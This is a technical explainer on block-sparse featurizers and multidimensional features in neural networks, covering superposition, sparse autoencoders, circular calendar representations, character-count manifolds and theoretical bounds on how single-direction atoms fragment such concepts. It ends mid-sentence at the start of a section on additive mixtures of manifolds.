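# Block-sparse featurizers and multidimensional features in neural networks

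## Features as single directions, and what a block adds

Block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) are a family of methods in interpretability, the field of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A featurizer takes the numbers a network computes partway through its work and rewrites them as a combination of a few parts from a large learned collection, which researchers try to match with concepts. In the most common kind, each part is a single direction in a high-dimensional space, whereas in a BSF each part is a block, a small group of directions that switches on or off as a whole. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced the name, but the idea of choosing variables in groups instead of one by one is older and comes from statistics and signal processing.

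Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* uses the concept of a tree to show why groups of directions are useful. A sapling, a redwood, a bonsai and a bare willow are all trees, but they differ in size, foliage and species. A single number for how strongly the tree concept is present doesn't capture these differences.

### Activations and directions

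A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Many vision models do the same for small patches of an image. The number of entries in an activation, d, is typically in the hundreds or thousands, so each activation is a point in a d-dimensional space.

The individual numbers seldom correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Directions that mix many neurons have proved easier to interpret. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, for which a layer might produce an activation that lies far along the directions for "tallness",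 "pyramid" and "peak".

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put this picture into a formula. If the concepts numbered 1, 2 and so on have directions $D_1, D_2, \dots$ and are present with strengths $z_1, z_2, \dots$, the activation is

$$x = z_1 D_1 + z_2 D_2 + \dots$$

This is the linear representation hypothesis. It has roots in an older finding about word vectors, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The way networks compute is also an argument for it. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can extract a concept in one step if the concept lies along a fixed direction. A concept encoded in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract.

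The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that every concept a network uses has its own direction, and the weak version is that some do. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that the strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week represented on a circle and numbers in addition problems represented on a spiral, while the weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. They counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, up from 16 at the end of 2023, and many of them base their tools on the hypothesis without testing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

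One case in the survey shows how probing for the wrong concept can produce an apparent counterexample to the claim that features are single directions. OthelloGPT is a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers tried to read the board from its activations with linear probes, simple classifiers that score an activation by its position along a direction. Probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a non-linear code. But probes that distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% in a middle layer.

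In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2022 formula, separated two claims that its wording had combined. The first is that each concept takes up a single dimension. The second is that concepts behave linearly: they combine by addition, and a stronger presence of a concept is a longer vector pointing the same way. Olah considers the second claim much deeper, because without it researchers would be "back to the drawing board", whereas most existing methods could adapt to multidimensional concepts with little change. A block-sparse featurizer drops the first claim but still combines concepts by addition.

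### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A space of d dimensions fits at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a large model presumably handles far more than d concepts. Elhage and colleagues showed how a network can get around this limit. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

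This packing is called superposition. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. A network can tolerate interference if few features are present at a time, because the total is then small enough for a threshold to remove. High-dimensional spaces also have room for far more features than the plane, since the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another can grow exponentially with d.

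Superposition makes the directions hard to find. The directions outnumber the axes, so no rotation can align each direction with its own axis, and an activation can be decomposed in many ways. Assuming that only a few concepts are present in any one input narrows the choice.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds in that assumption. It is a small auxiliary network trained on activations from the model under study. Its learned directions are called atoms. Let G be the number of atoms, usually much larger than d, and k the number allowed to be active at once. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted a version that processes an activation x in three steps.

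1. Encode: subtract a learned offset $c$ and compute a score for every atom, $a_g = w_g \cdot (x - c)$, where $w_g$ is a learned vector of weights.
2. Select: keep the k largest scores and set the others to zero. This is the TopK rule, and the resulting list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_G$ is the code.
3. Decode: rebuild the activation as $\hat{x} = c + \sum_g z_g D_g$, where $D_g$ is the direction of atom g.

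Training adjusts $w_g$, $D_g$ and $c$ to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ small. It uses no labels, so any match between atoms and concepts has to come from learning to rebuild $x$ from $k$ atoms. Bricken and colleagues had earlier added a penalty on the total size of the code instead of using TopK. The penalty sets the number of active atoms only indirectly and shrinks their strengths toward zero. TopK avoids both problems, and Gao and colleagues used it to train an autoencoder with 16 million atoms on GPT-4.

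The usual score for the result is the share of variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and both sums run over a test set. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A high R² is necessary for a faithful account of the activations, but it is weak evidence that the atoms mean anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by scattering atoms everywhere, with no structure at all. R² also weighs all errors of a given size alike, whatever the network does with the direction concerned. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

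Another difficulty is that the number of atoms that represent a concept depends on the size of the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on the same small language model. With 512 atoms, one responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 atoms, three did, and with 16,384, many more did, a pattern they called feature splitting. Of the three base64 atoms, one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that decode into readable text. These are real distinctions, so splitting isn't always a defect. It becomes a problem when a concept varies continuously, as the orientation of a curve does. Atoms then cover the range in slices, which is called tiling, and the boundaries between slices need not correspond to anything in the concept.

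### Intrinsic dimension and span

"Multidimensional" can mean two things here, and they can differ even for simple shapes. As a concept varies, the activations trace out a curve or surface called the concept manifold. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to locate a point on it. Its span is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it after the offset is subtracted.

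| Shape | Coordinates of a point | Intrinsic dimension | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | (t) | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | (cos t, sin t) | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | (cos t, sin t, t) | 1 | 3 |

One number, t, fixes the position in every row, but a curve can span several directions. A circle spans two and a helix spans three. A curve with coordinates (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) spans four, and each additional frequency adds two more.

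A linear decoder can only add up directions, so the number of directions a featurizer needs for a concept depends on the concept's span. One atom can represent a line segment, but a circle needs at least two directions and a helix three, even though both curves have an intrinsic dimension of one. Fel and colleagues assume that each concept fits in a block of b directions, which requires its span to have at most b dimensions. This is stricter than assuming a low intrinsic dimension, which does not guarantee a small span. Block size also does not determine the intrinsic dimension of the contents, since a block of three directions may hold a solid cloud of points or a thin curve.

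### The days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle. An idealised version shows what a block adds. In it, the seven days sit at equal steps around a circle centred on zero, and the radius represents how strongly the concept is present.

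A single direction pointing at Monday gives full-strength readings of 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Tuesday and Sunday are therefore indistinguishable. Tilting the direction slightly breaks the ties, but the reading still depends on both strength and position, so Monday at half strength gives 0.5, a lower reading than Tuesday at full strength. A single direction also works poorly as a detector for days of the week in general, because the seven readings sum to zero wherever it points and some are always negative.

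A sparse autoencoder can avoid this by using more atoms, for instance one per day. On a Tuesday, the Tuesday atom scores 1, higher than its neighbours, and is selected. If the network also adds a component common to all seven days, another atom can represent that component and act as the general detector. The code then contains all the information, but divides it among up to eight atoms. It doesn't show that these atoms belong together or that Tuesday is next to Wednesday, so someone has to work that out afterwards by comparing atoms.

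A block with b = 2 covers the same circle with one unit. The decoding formula is still $\hat{x} = c + \sum_g z_g D_g$, but $z_g$ is now a list of b numbers and $D_g$ a stack of b directions. Setting b = 1 gives a sparse autoencoder again. Tuesday at full strength has the code (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday has (0.62, −0.78). At full strength, the codes for all seven days have length 1. This length, called the block norm, indicates that the text mentions a day, and the angle indicates which day. Monday at half strength becomes (0.5, 0), with the same angle as before and half the norm. The circles in real networks are noisy and may sit off-centre, so the norm and angle will separate these two pieces of information less cleanly than in this example.

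The two coordinates of a block have no meaning individually, because rotating the pair of directions within their plane changes both coordinates but not the norm or the reconstruction. The featurizer must also select both coordinates or neither. Swann, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, explain that if a featurizer could select them separately, the norm would no longer measure the presence of one concept, and the block would become a set of ordinary atoms.

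Seven single-direction atoms could reasonably be enough to describe the days of the week if they are discrete. Olah's note for Anthropic suggests that a continuous concept is the more natural description if a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, because points between the days then have meaning. The case for blocks therefore depends first on whether networks contain continuous concepts like this, which separate directions would describe less well. The Othello episode is a reason for caution, since a code that looked non-linear turned out to be linear once researchers looked for a different concept.

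Even if such concepts exist, block methods may not find them. Training rewards reconstruction, and a featurizer can reconstruct well while dividing the concepts up wrongly. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, saw this happen in synthetic data whose true features they knew. Some curved features were split across two blocks, and some blocks combined up to three separate straight-line features.

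The hardest problem is recognising a false block in a real network, where the true features are unknown. Three unrelated concepts in one block also produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, and the block may reconstruct them very well, so neither a plot of the cloud nor a high R² is enough to distinguish a false block from a real multidimensional concept.

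## Concepts observed to need more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues proposed a statistical criterion for distinguishing a multidimensional concept from a bundle of simpler ones, and used it to search language models for concepts that no single direction could represent. Most of the evidence that such concepts exist comes from their study and a handful of later ones, which used sparse autoencoders, probes and interventions rather than block-sparse featurizers.

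### Irreducible features

In this framework a feature assigns a point with several coordinates to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits them into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

- $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The feature is then separable. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
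- The points fall into two sets that do not overlap, and $b$ is constant on one of them, so that this set has fewer dimensions. The feature is then a mixture. The example here is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own axis.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. Real activations seldom satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also defined two indices that measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

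$$S(f) = \min I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing $a$ reveals about $b$, and the minimum runs over all rotations. Despite the name, a low value means that the feature is easy to separate. The mixture index is

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

$M$ is the largest fraction of points for which $v \cdot f + c$ can be made nearly zero by choosing one direction $v$ and one offset $c$. "Nearly zero" means within $\varepsilon$ times the typical size of $v \cdot f + c$. A high $M$ means that many of the points lie in a thin, flat slab. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high $S$ and a low $M$.

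Days of the week and dog breeds are both mutually exclusive, but only the days are a candidate for a multidimensional feature, because the two are arranged differently. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, seven equally common breeds on seven axes have a mixture index of 6/7, or 0.86, because the beagle axis, for example, is zero for the other six breeds. Seven days spaced equally around a circle have an index of 2/7, or 0.29, because no slab that thin contains more than two of them. An evenly filled circle has an index of about 0.22. A circle isn't separable either; its coordinates satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, so knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

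### Searching for circles

When atoms tile a circle, neighbouring atoms point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues used this to search sparse autoencoders, including some that others had trained on GPT-2 and some they trained themselves on Mistral 7B. They grouped atoms with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting clouds of points.

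About 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 were sorted into 1,000 groups. Each group was scored by projecting its points onto pairs of principal components, the directions along which the points vary most, and averaging the two indices, $S$ and $M$, over these planes. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Ranked by $S \times (1 - M)$, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, but the months dropped to 105th when the indices were combined differently. The indices help shorten a list of candidates, but a person still has to decide which ones are real.

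Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 500 of the GPT-2 groups and 2,000 of the 2,700 groups from layer 8 of Mistral. They found the days and months again but no other clearly irreducible feature. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the grouping missed them. On the Mistral circles, the word "winter" fell between December and January, and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday.

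### Does the network use the circle?

A network may represent days or months on a circle without using that circle, so Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and changed where the day or month lay on the circle. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has the circles too.

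The intervention had three steps.

1. Fit a linear map from the five main components of the activation at the word "Monday" to Monday's position on a unit circle, and likewise for the other days.
2. Replace that position with the position of another day, say Thursday.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, and see whether the answer shifts to the one that is right for Thursday.

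The outcome measure was the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one. In early layers, changing the circle had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation, and usually a larger one than replacing all five components. The plane found by grouping atoms also worked, though it had been learned without labels. In layer 8 of Mistral, it gave an average difference of −2.01, against −2.58 for the fitted map. When Engels and colleagues applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the plane from the atoms still gave −2.32, while the fitted map had no effect (0.03).

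They also tested phrases similar to Olah's "midnight on Tuesday". In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lay towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" towards Wednesday, so positions between the days have a meaning. For this test, they observed the activations but did not intervene on them.

These tests show that the circle carries enough information to determine the answer when the rest of the activation is uninformative, but they don't show how the network does the sum. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models above, adds ordinary numbers rather than rotating around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

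Feucht and colleagues located small subspaces in layer 18 that hold the result of the addition. When they copied the contents of these subspaces from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, produced 14 and never a month. Probes detected the calendar circle at the word "August" in many layers, but at the end of the prompt, where the addition takes place, they did not reliably detect it until layers 22 to 25.

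The claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks is therefore too strong for this model. The model still represents the sum in more than one dimension, on several circles with periods such as 5, 10 and 20, which suit decimal numbers, instead of the calendar's 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

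### Counting characters towards a line break

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a multidimensional concept through more of a computation. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. Haiku could do this for every width they tried, from 15 to 150 characters.

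Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variance. In the terms introduced earlier, the curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and a span of about six. A single direction still predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985, which is possible because the projection onto one direction can rise steadily along a curved path.

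Two interventions tested whether the model uses this subspace. Erasing it greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the other experiment, Gurnee and colleagues took a text that ended 42 characters into a line and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is a more natural test than the one with weekdays because it left the rest of the activation unchanged, while the weekday test replaced everything else with its average.

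Haiku uses the extra dimensions to compare the current count with the line width. Attention heads use dot products to compare the vector at one token with the vectors at earlier tokens. Some heads in Haiku apply a linear map that rotates the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so that a count of 45, for example, lines up with a width slightly above 45. The dot product is then largest when the line is almost full. This would not work with one-dimensional codes, because the product of two numbers keeps growing as either one grows and does not peak where they match.

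Precision is another reason to represent counts in more than one dimension. If 150 counts lay along a single ray, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the largest counts had enormous vectors. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours distinct with vectors of similar length. The heads that compare count and width have a similar problem because each head's output lies almost along a line. One head, for example, responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku sums the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which produces a two-dimensional curve that keeps such values apart.

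Work on other models supports part of this account. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found atoms in open models with hill-shaped responses to position, each strongest in its own range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a model's activations and obtained an R² of 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150 but only 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300, so the helix fits only a limited range. The same study trained versions of the model to arrange the counts in a prescribed shape. The average line-breaking error was 7.3 characters with the helix and 8.4 with an evenly spaced line, but 4.6 when the model was trained directly on the task, so the task evidently requires more than an ideal helix.

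### Why networks form curves

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the hues on a colour wheel. If the network gives each value its own direction, and small changes in the value produce small changes in direction, then the directions must form a shape with the same topology as the set of values. This shape is a curve for a range of years and a closed loop for the dates of a year.

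This doesn't explain why the curve bends into more dimensions than seem necessary. Modell and colleagues propose that bending makes more functions of the represented quantity available to later layers. If a quantity $z$ lies along a simple arc, a weighted sum can recover $z$ but generally not $z^2$ or $z^3$. A curve with separate coordinates for these powers makes them available in one step. Making every polynomial up to degree $p$ available takes about $p + 2$ dimensions. They offer this as a working hypothesis and did not test it by intervention.

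Modell and colleagues tested whether distances along the curve that represents a concept match distances in the concept itself. They proved that if similarity between directions falls off smoothly with distance in the concept, lengths along the curve are proportional to lengths in the concept. Dates of the year in a text-embedding model from OpenAI fitted well, with a correlation of 0.97. Years in GPT-2 lay in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. Measuring time on a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, raised the correlation to 0.99. That scale is plausible, but they adopted it after the ordinary one had failed, which makes the fit less convincing.

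Their plots also show that the weekday and month circles in Mistral rise and fall along a third dimension, which the usual view from above hides. A block with b = 2 could not fully represent such a loop.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shapes to the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so that March and May co-occur about as often, relative to how common each is, as June and August. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding months $i$ and $j$ together and $P_i$ the probability of month $i$, this symmetry is

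$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j).$$

A table with this symmetry repeats the same row for each month, shifted by one step. The patterns that best summarise such a table are sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrences, keep the strongest patterns. If $\theta_i$ is the position of month $i$ in the year, expressed as an angle, its vector is therefore proportional to

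$$(a_1 \cos\theta_i,\; a_1 \sin\theta_i,\; a_2 \cos 2\theta_i,\; a_2 \sin 2\theta_i,\; \dots).$$

Karkada and colleagues derived the sizes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for co-occurrences that fade exponentially with distance. These sizes shrink as the frequency rises, so the first two coordinates trace a large circle and the later ones add smaller ripples. For the same reason, historical years give a rippled curve, but it is open because years don't wrap around. These predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

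When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "hurricane", are seasonal, and their co-occurrences with individual months are enough to restore the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those between musical chords, where it predicts the circle of fifths.

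If text statistics alone can produce a circle, finding one in a network is little evidence of what the network does with it. This would explain why GPT-2 has circles for days and months but can't do calendar arithmetic. It is also a reason to rely more on interventions than on plots, especially since principal component analysis can produce circular plots from data with no cyclic concept behind them.

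### The case for many single directions

All these shapes are also compatible with single-direction features, because a family of correlated atoms can tile a circle or a helix. Gurnee and colleagues began with such a family, in which ten atoms covered the character count. For example, one covered about 35 to 55 characters and another 45 to 65. Two atoms were active at once for most counts, and the ten together reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks.

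Reconstruction can't settle which description is right, since both reproduce the same activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an autoencoder that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry, but can still organise it badly. The irreducibility criterion doesn't settle the question either. It excludes parts that are independent or that never occur together, but overlapping atoms on a curve are not independent and do sometimes occur together.

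Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten atoms on points from a perfect circle, and the atoms spread out around it in arbitrary positions. This favours treating the circle, rather than each atom, as the unit. For the character count, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges. They suggest that the start of the line of text acts as an anchor, which a circle lacks. Some atoms did split further by line width.

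Steering experiments don't settle whether a concept is one multidimensional feature or several separate directions. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B gradually from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output changed smoothly. Gradually replacing a Wednesday atom with a Thursday atom would also produce a smooth change. Engels and colleagues placed the weekday at arbitrary points inside and outside the circle and concluded that Mistral reads the day from the angle, but seven separate directions in the same plane would also divide it by angle. These results do support the view that the directions belong together.

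The attention heads in the line-break study are more directly relevant to the dispute. Their operation can be described geometrically, as one rotation that shifts every count at once, or in terms of atoms, as a table of interactions between each atom for the count and each atom for the width. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid but call the extra detail of the second a "complexity tax". The geometric description also helped them make a correct prediction. After finding one head that rotates the curve, they expected to find others with different offsets, and they did. But they needed the atoms to get that far. Their first attempt, with probes and interventions alone, failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

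The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama also fit both views. Each neuron writes along a single direction, but all those with period 5 write into the same plane, and the sum of their contributions points to the answer. For period 2, which only separates odd from even, one direction is enough. Single directions are therefore real parts of the mechanism, and the argument for a larger unit is that it describes their combined effect more simply.

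### How few concepts researchers have tested

Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama-3.1-8B. The colours are unusual because they form a surface, with hue running around it and lightness also varying, so their intrinsic dimension is more than one. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports curves for days, months and ages in Mistral-7B. Moving along the age curve made the model favour "senior" over "child".

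Researchers have used interventions to study only a few of these concepts: days, months, hours, numbers, character counts, ages, temperatures and colours. Gurnee and colleagues traced the use of character counts to individual attention heads, and Feucht and colleagues traced addition with numbers, days, months and hours to individual neurons. The interventions on ages, temperatures and colours only moved activations from one value towards another and recorded how the output changed. Nearly all the concepts are quantities or cycles whose order was known in advance, so researchers could fit a circle or compute an average for each value. Modell and colleagues point out that it is hard even to propose suitable distances for a concept such as emotion. Engels and colleagues ran the broadest search without a target, which covered about 2,500 groups of atoms and found five clear cases, all from the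 calendar. This is good evidence that some concepts need several dimensions, but it doesn't allow a reliable estimate of how many do.

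## The theory of why single directions fragment a multidimensional concept

A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle with two atoms or with dozens. Theorists have proposed that training might lead to dozens because of the limit on how many atoms can be active at once, or because of the penalty that keeps codes sparse. A more general argument, which also leads to a formula for selecting blocks, is that the autoencoder is built on a wrong assumption about the structure of the activations.

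### Too few active atoms

Suppose a concept's points form a circle of radius 1 around zero, only one atom may be active at a time, and every reconstruction must come within 0.1 of its target. An atom whose coefficient can be positive or negative reproduces the points on a line through the centre. A point at an angle φ from that line has an error of sin φ, which stays below 0.1 up to 5.74°. Each atom therefore covers two arcs of 11.48°, one at each end of its line, and covering the circle takes 16 atoms. In most sparse autoencoders, coefficients cannot be negative, so each atom covers only one arc and the circle takes 32. For a maximum error of 0.01, the two counts rise to 158 and 315.

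The problem disappears when two atoms can be active at once. Two perpendicular atoms with signed coefficients reproduce every point exactly. If coefficients cannot be negative, three atoms spaced 120° apart are enough, because every point lies between two of them.

Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version. Let $s$ be the concept's span, $t$ the distance of its points from zero, $\varepsilon$ the largest error allowed and $k$ the number of atoms that may be active. If $k < s$, the number of atoms $N$ must satisfy

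$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(s-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on the error. The proof compares areas on a sphere.

1. Any $k$ atoms span a flat subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. The points of the sphere that lie within $\varepsilon$ of this subspace form a band, whose area is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{s-k}$.
2. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ atoms out of $N$, so there are at most $kN^k$ bands.
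3. Together the bands must cover the concept's points, so $kN^k(\varepsilon/t)^{s-k}$ cannot fall below a fixed amount. Solving for $N$ gives the bound.

The exponent falls quickly as more atoms are allowed to be active. Cutting the error to a tenth has the following effect for a concept with a span of six.

| Active atoms (k) | Exponent | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100,000 times |
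| 2 | 2 | 100 times |
| 3 | 1 | 10 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 times |
| 6 | none | none: six signed atoms are exact |

The bound holds only when the activity budget is below the concept's dimension and the points at distance $t$ fill a patch of the sphere in the concept's subspace. A circle meets the second condition because it is the whole sphere in a two-dimensional subspace. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku does not, because it is a one-dimensional curve winding through about six dimensions. Covering it with one active atom at a time takes a number of atoms roughly proportional to $t/\varepsilon$, as for a circle, rather than to $(t/\varepsilon)^5$. The steepest growth therefore applies to concepts that vary in many independent ways, whereas most of the concepts researchers have confirmed are curves.

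Ordinary budgets are also much larger than these spans. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, trained TopK autoencoders with k between 64 and 256. At such budgets, the bound can matter only if many concepts share the atoms, leaving very few for each. Dalili and Mahdavi extended their result to sums of several concepts by adding noise and interference to $\varepsilon$, but the extension requires the total number of active atoms to be smaller than the span of a single concept.

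One experiment tested the effect of a shared budget on synthetic activations, each the sum of four out of 256 known features with between 1 and 16 dimensions. It measured fragmentation by counting the atoms that accounted for 90% of each feature's representation. With a budget of 64 active atoms (k = 64), a TopK autoencoder used 8.1 atoms for a four-dimensional feature and 31.8 for a 16-dimensional one, or about two per dimension, as expected if each axis takes one atom for each sign. With k = 32, the four-dimensional features still took 8.0 atoms, but the 16-dimensional ones took 646.8, and the variance explained within their subspaces fell from 92.6% to 47.1%. Fragmentation thus increased abruptly when the budget became tight. The 12-dimensional features took only 22.7 atoms, so exceeding an equal share of the budget, eight atoms per feature, was not enough to cause this increase.

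Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that fragmentation means more training data is needed, because every atom needs examples from its own region. Their bounds do not support this for a circle. At 10% error and 95% confidence, giving each of 16 atoms one example takes at least 86 samples, while their guarantee for estimating the plane requires about 530,000 samples for activations of GPT-2's size. The guarantee probably requires far more samples than necessary, but the two bounds favour subspaces only when the concept has many more than two dimensions.

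### The L1 penalty

Some autoencoders limit activity with a penalty on the total size of the code, known as an L1 penalty. The loss for one activation is then

$$\tfrac12 \Big\lVert x - \sum_g z_g D_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_g |z_g|.$$

Dalili and Mahdavi show that this loss favours extra atoms even when any number may be active. Their argument is easiest to follow in two dimensions, with two perpendicular atoms and a point $x = (x_1, x_2)$ whose coordinates are both greater than $\lambda$.

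1. The best coefficient for each atom minimises $\tfrac12(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda z_i$, which gives $z_i = x_i - \lambda$.
2. The reconstruction therefore misses the target by $(\lambda, \lambda)$, although the two atoms could reproduce it exactly.
3. Add a third atom along the diagonal, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Its overlap with the missing part is $(\lambda + \lambda)/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2\,\lambda$.
4. Giving this atom a small coefficient $z_3$ lowers the error term by $\sqrt2\,\lambda z_3 - z_3^2/2$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda z_3$. Since $\sqrt2$ is greater than 1, the loss falls. With the other coefficients fixed, the best choice is $z_3 \approx 0.41\lambda$, which saves about $0.086\lambda^2$.

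For other points, the autoencoder can leave the third atom off without raising the loss, so the average loss over the circle falls. In $s$ dimensions, the overlap in step 3 becomes $\sqrt{s}\,\lambda$, and any new direction inside the concept's subspace lowers the loss. Dalili and Mahdavi also considered an autoencoder whose spare atoms are copies of the original axes. Rotating one copy even slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss, so the compact solution is not a local minimum.

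Single directions fragment a multidimensional concept because the coefficients on unit-length atoms always add up to at least the length of the vector they produce, and they equal it only if all the active atoms point the same way. The point (0.71, 0.71) has length 1, but reaching it along the two axes takes coefficients totalling 1.41, while an atom aimed directly at it takes a coefficient of only 1. For a full circle, adding an atom in a gap between existing ones therefore always lowers the loss, so no finite number of atoms is best.

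The proof assumes that the concept is isolated and spread evenly over a sphere, and that each input gets the best possible code. A real encoder computes codes in a single pass, so its codes may not be the best possible. The proof also does not cover TopK training, which limits the number of active atoms but does not penalize the size of their coefficients. With k = 2, two perpendicular signed atoms reconstruct the circle without error, so adding a diagonal atom cannot reduce the loss.

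For TopK, Fel and colleagues suggest a different reason for fragmentation. Representing a concept faithfully takes as many active atoms as its span has dimensions, while a single atom pointing toward the right region approximates it roughly and leaves the rest of the budget for other concepts. They argue that as the budget tightens, the best solution covers each concept with many local atoms. They make this argument in a remark, without proof, and like the covering bound, it depends on a tight budget.

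### Capture, shattering and dilution

To define fragmentation precisely, Bhalla and colleagues use a model called the additive mixture of manifolds. An activation is a sum

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} m_i,$$

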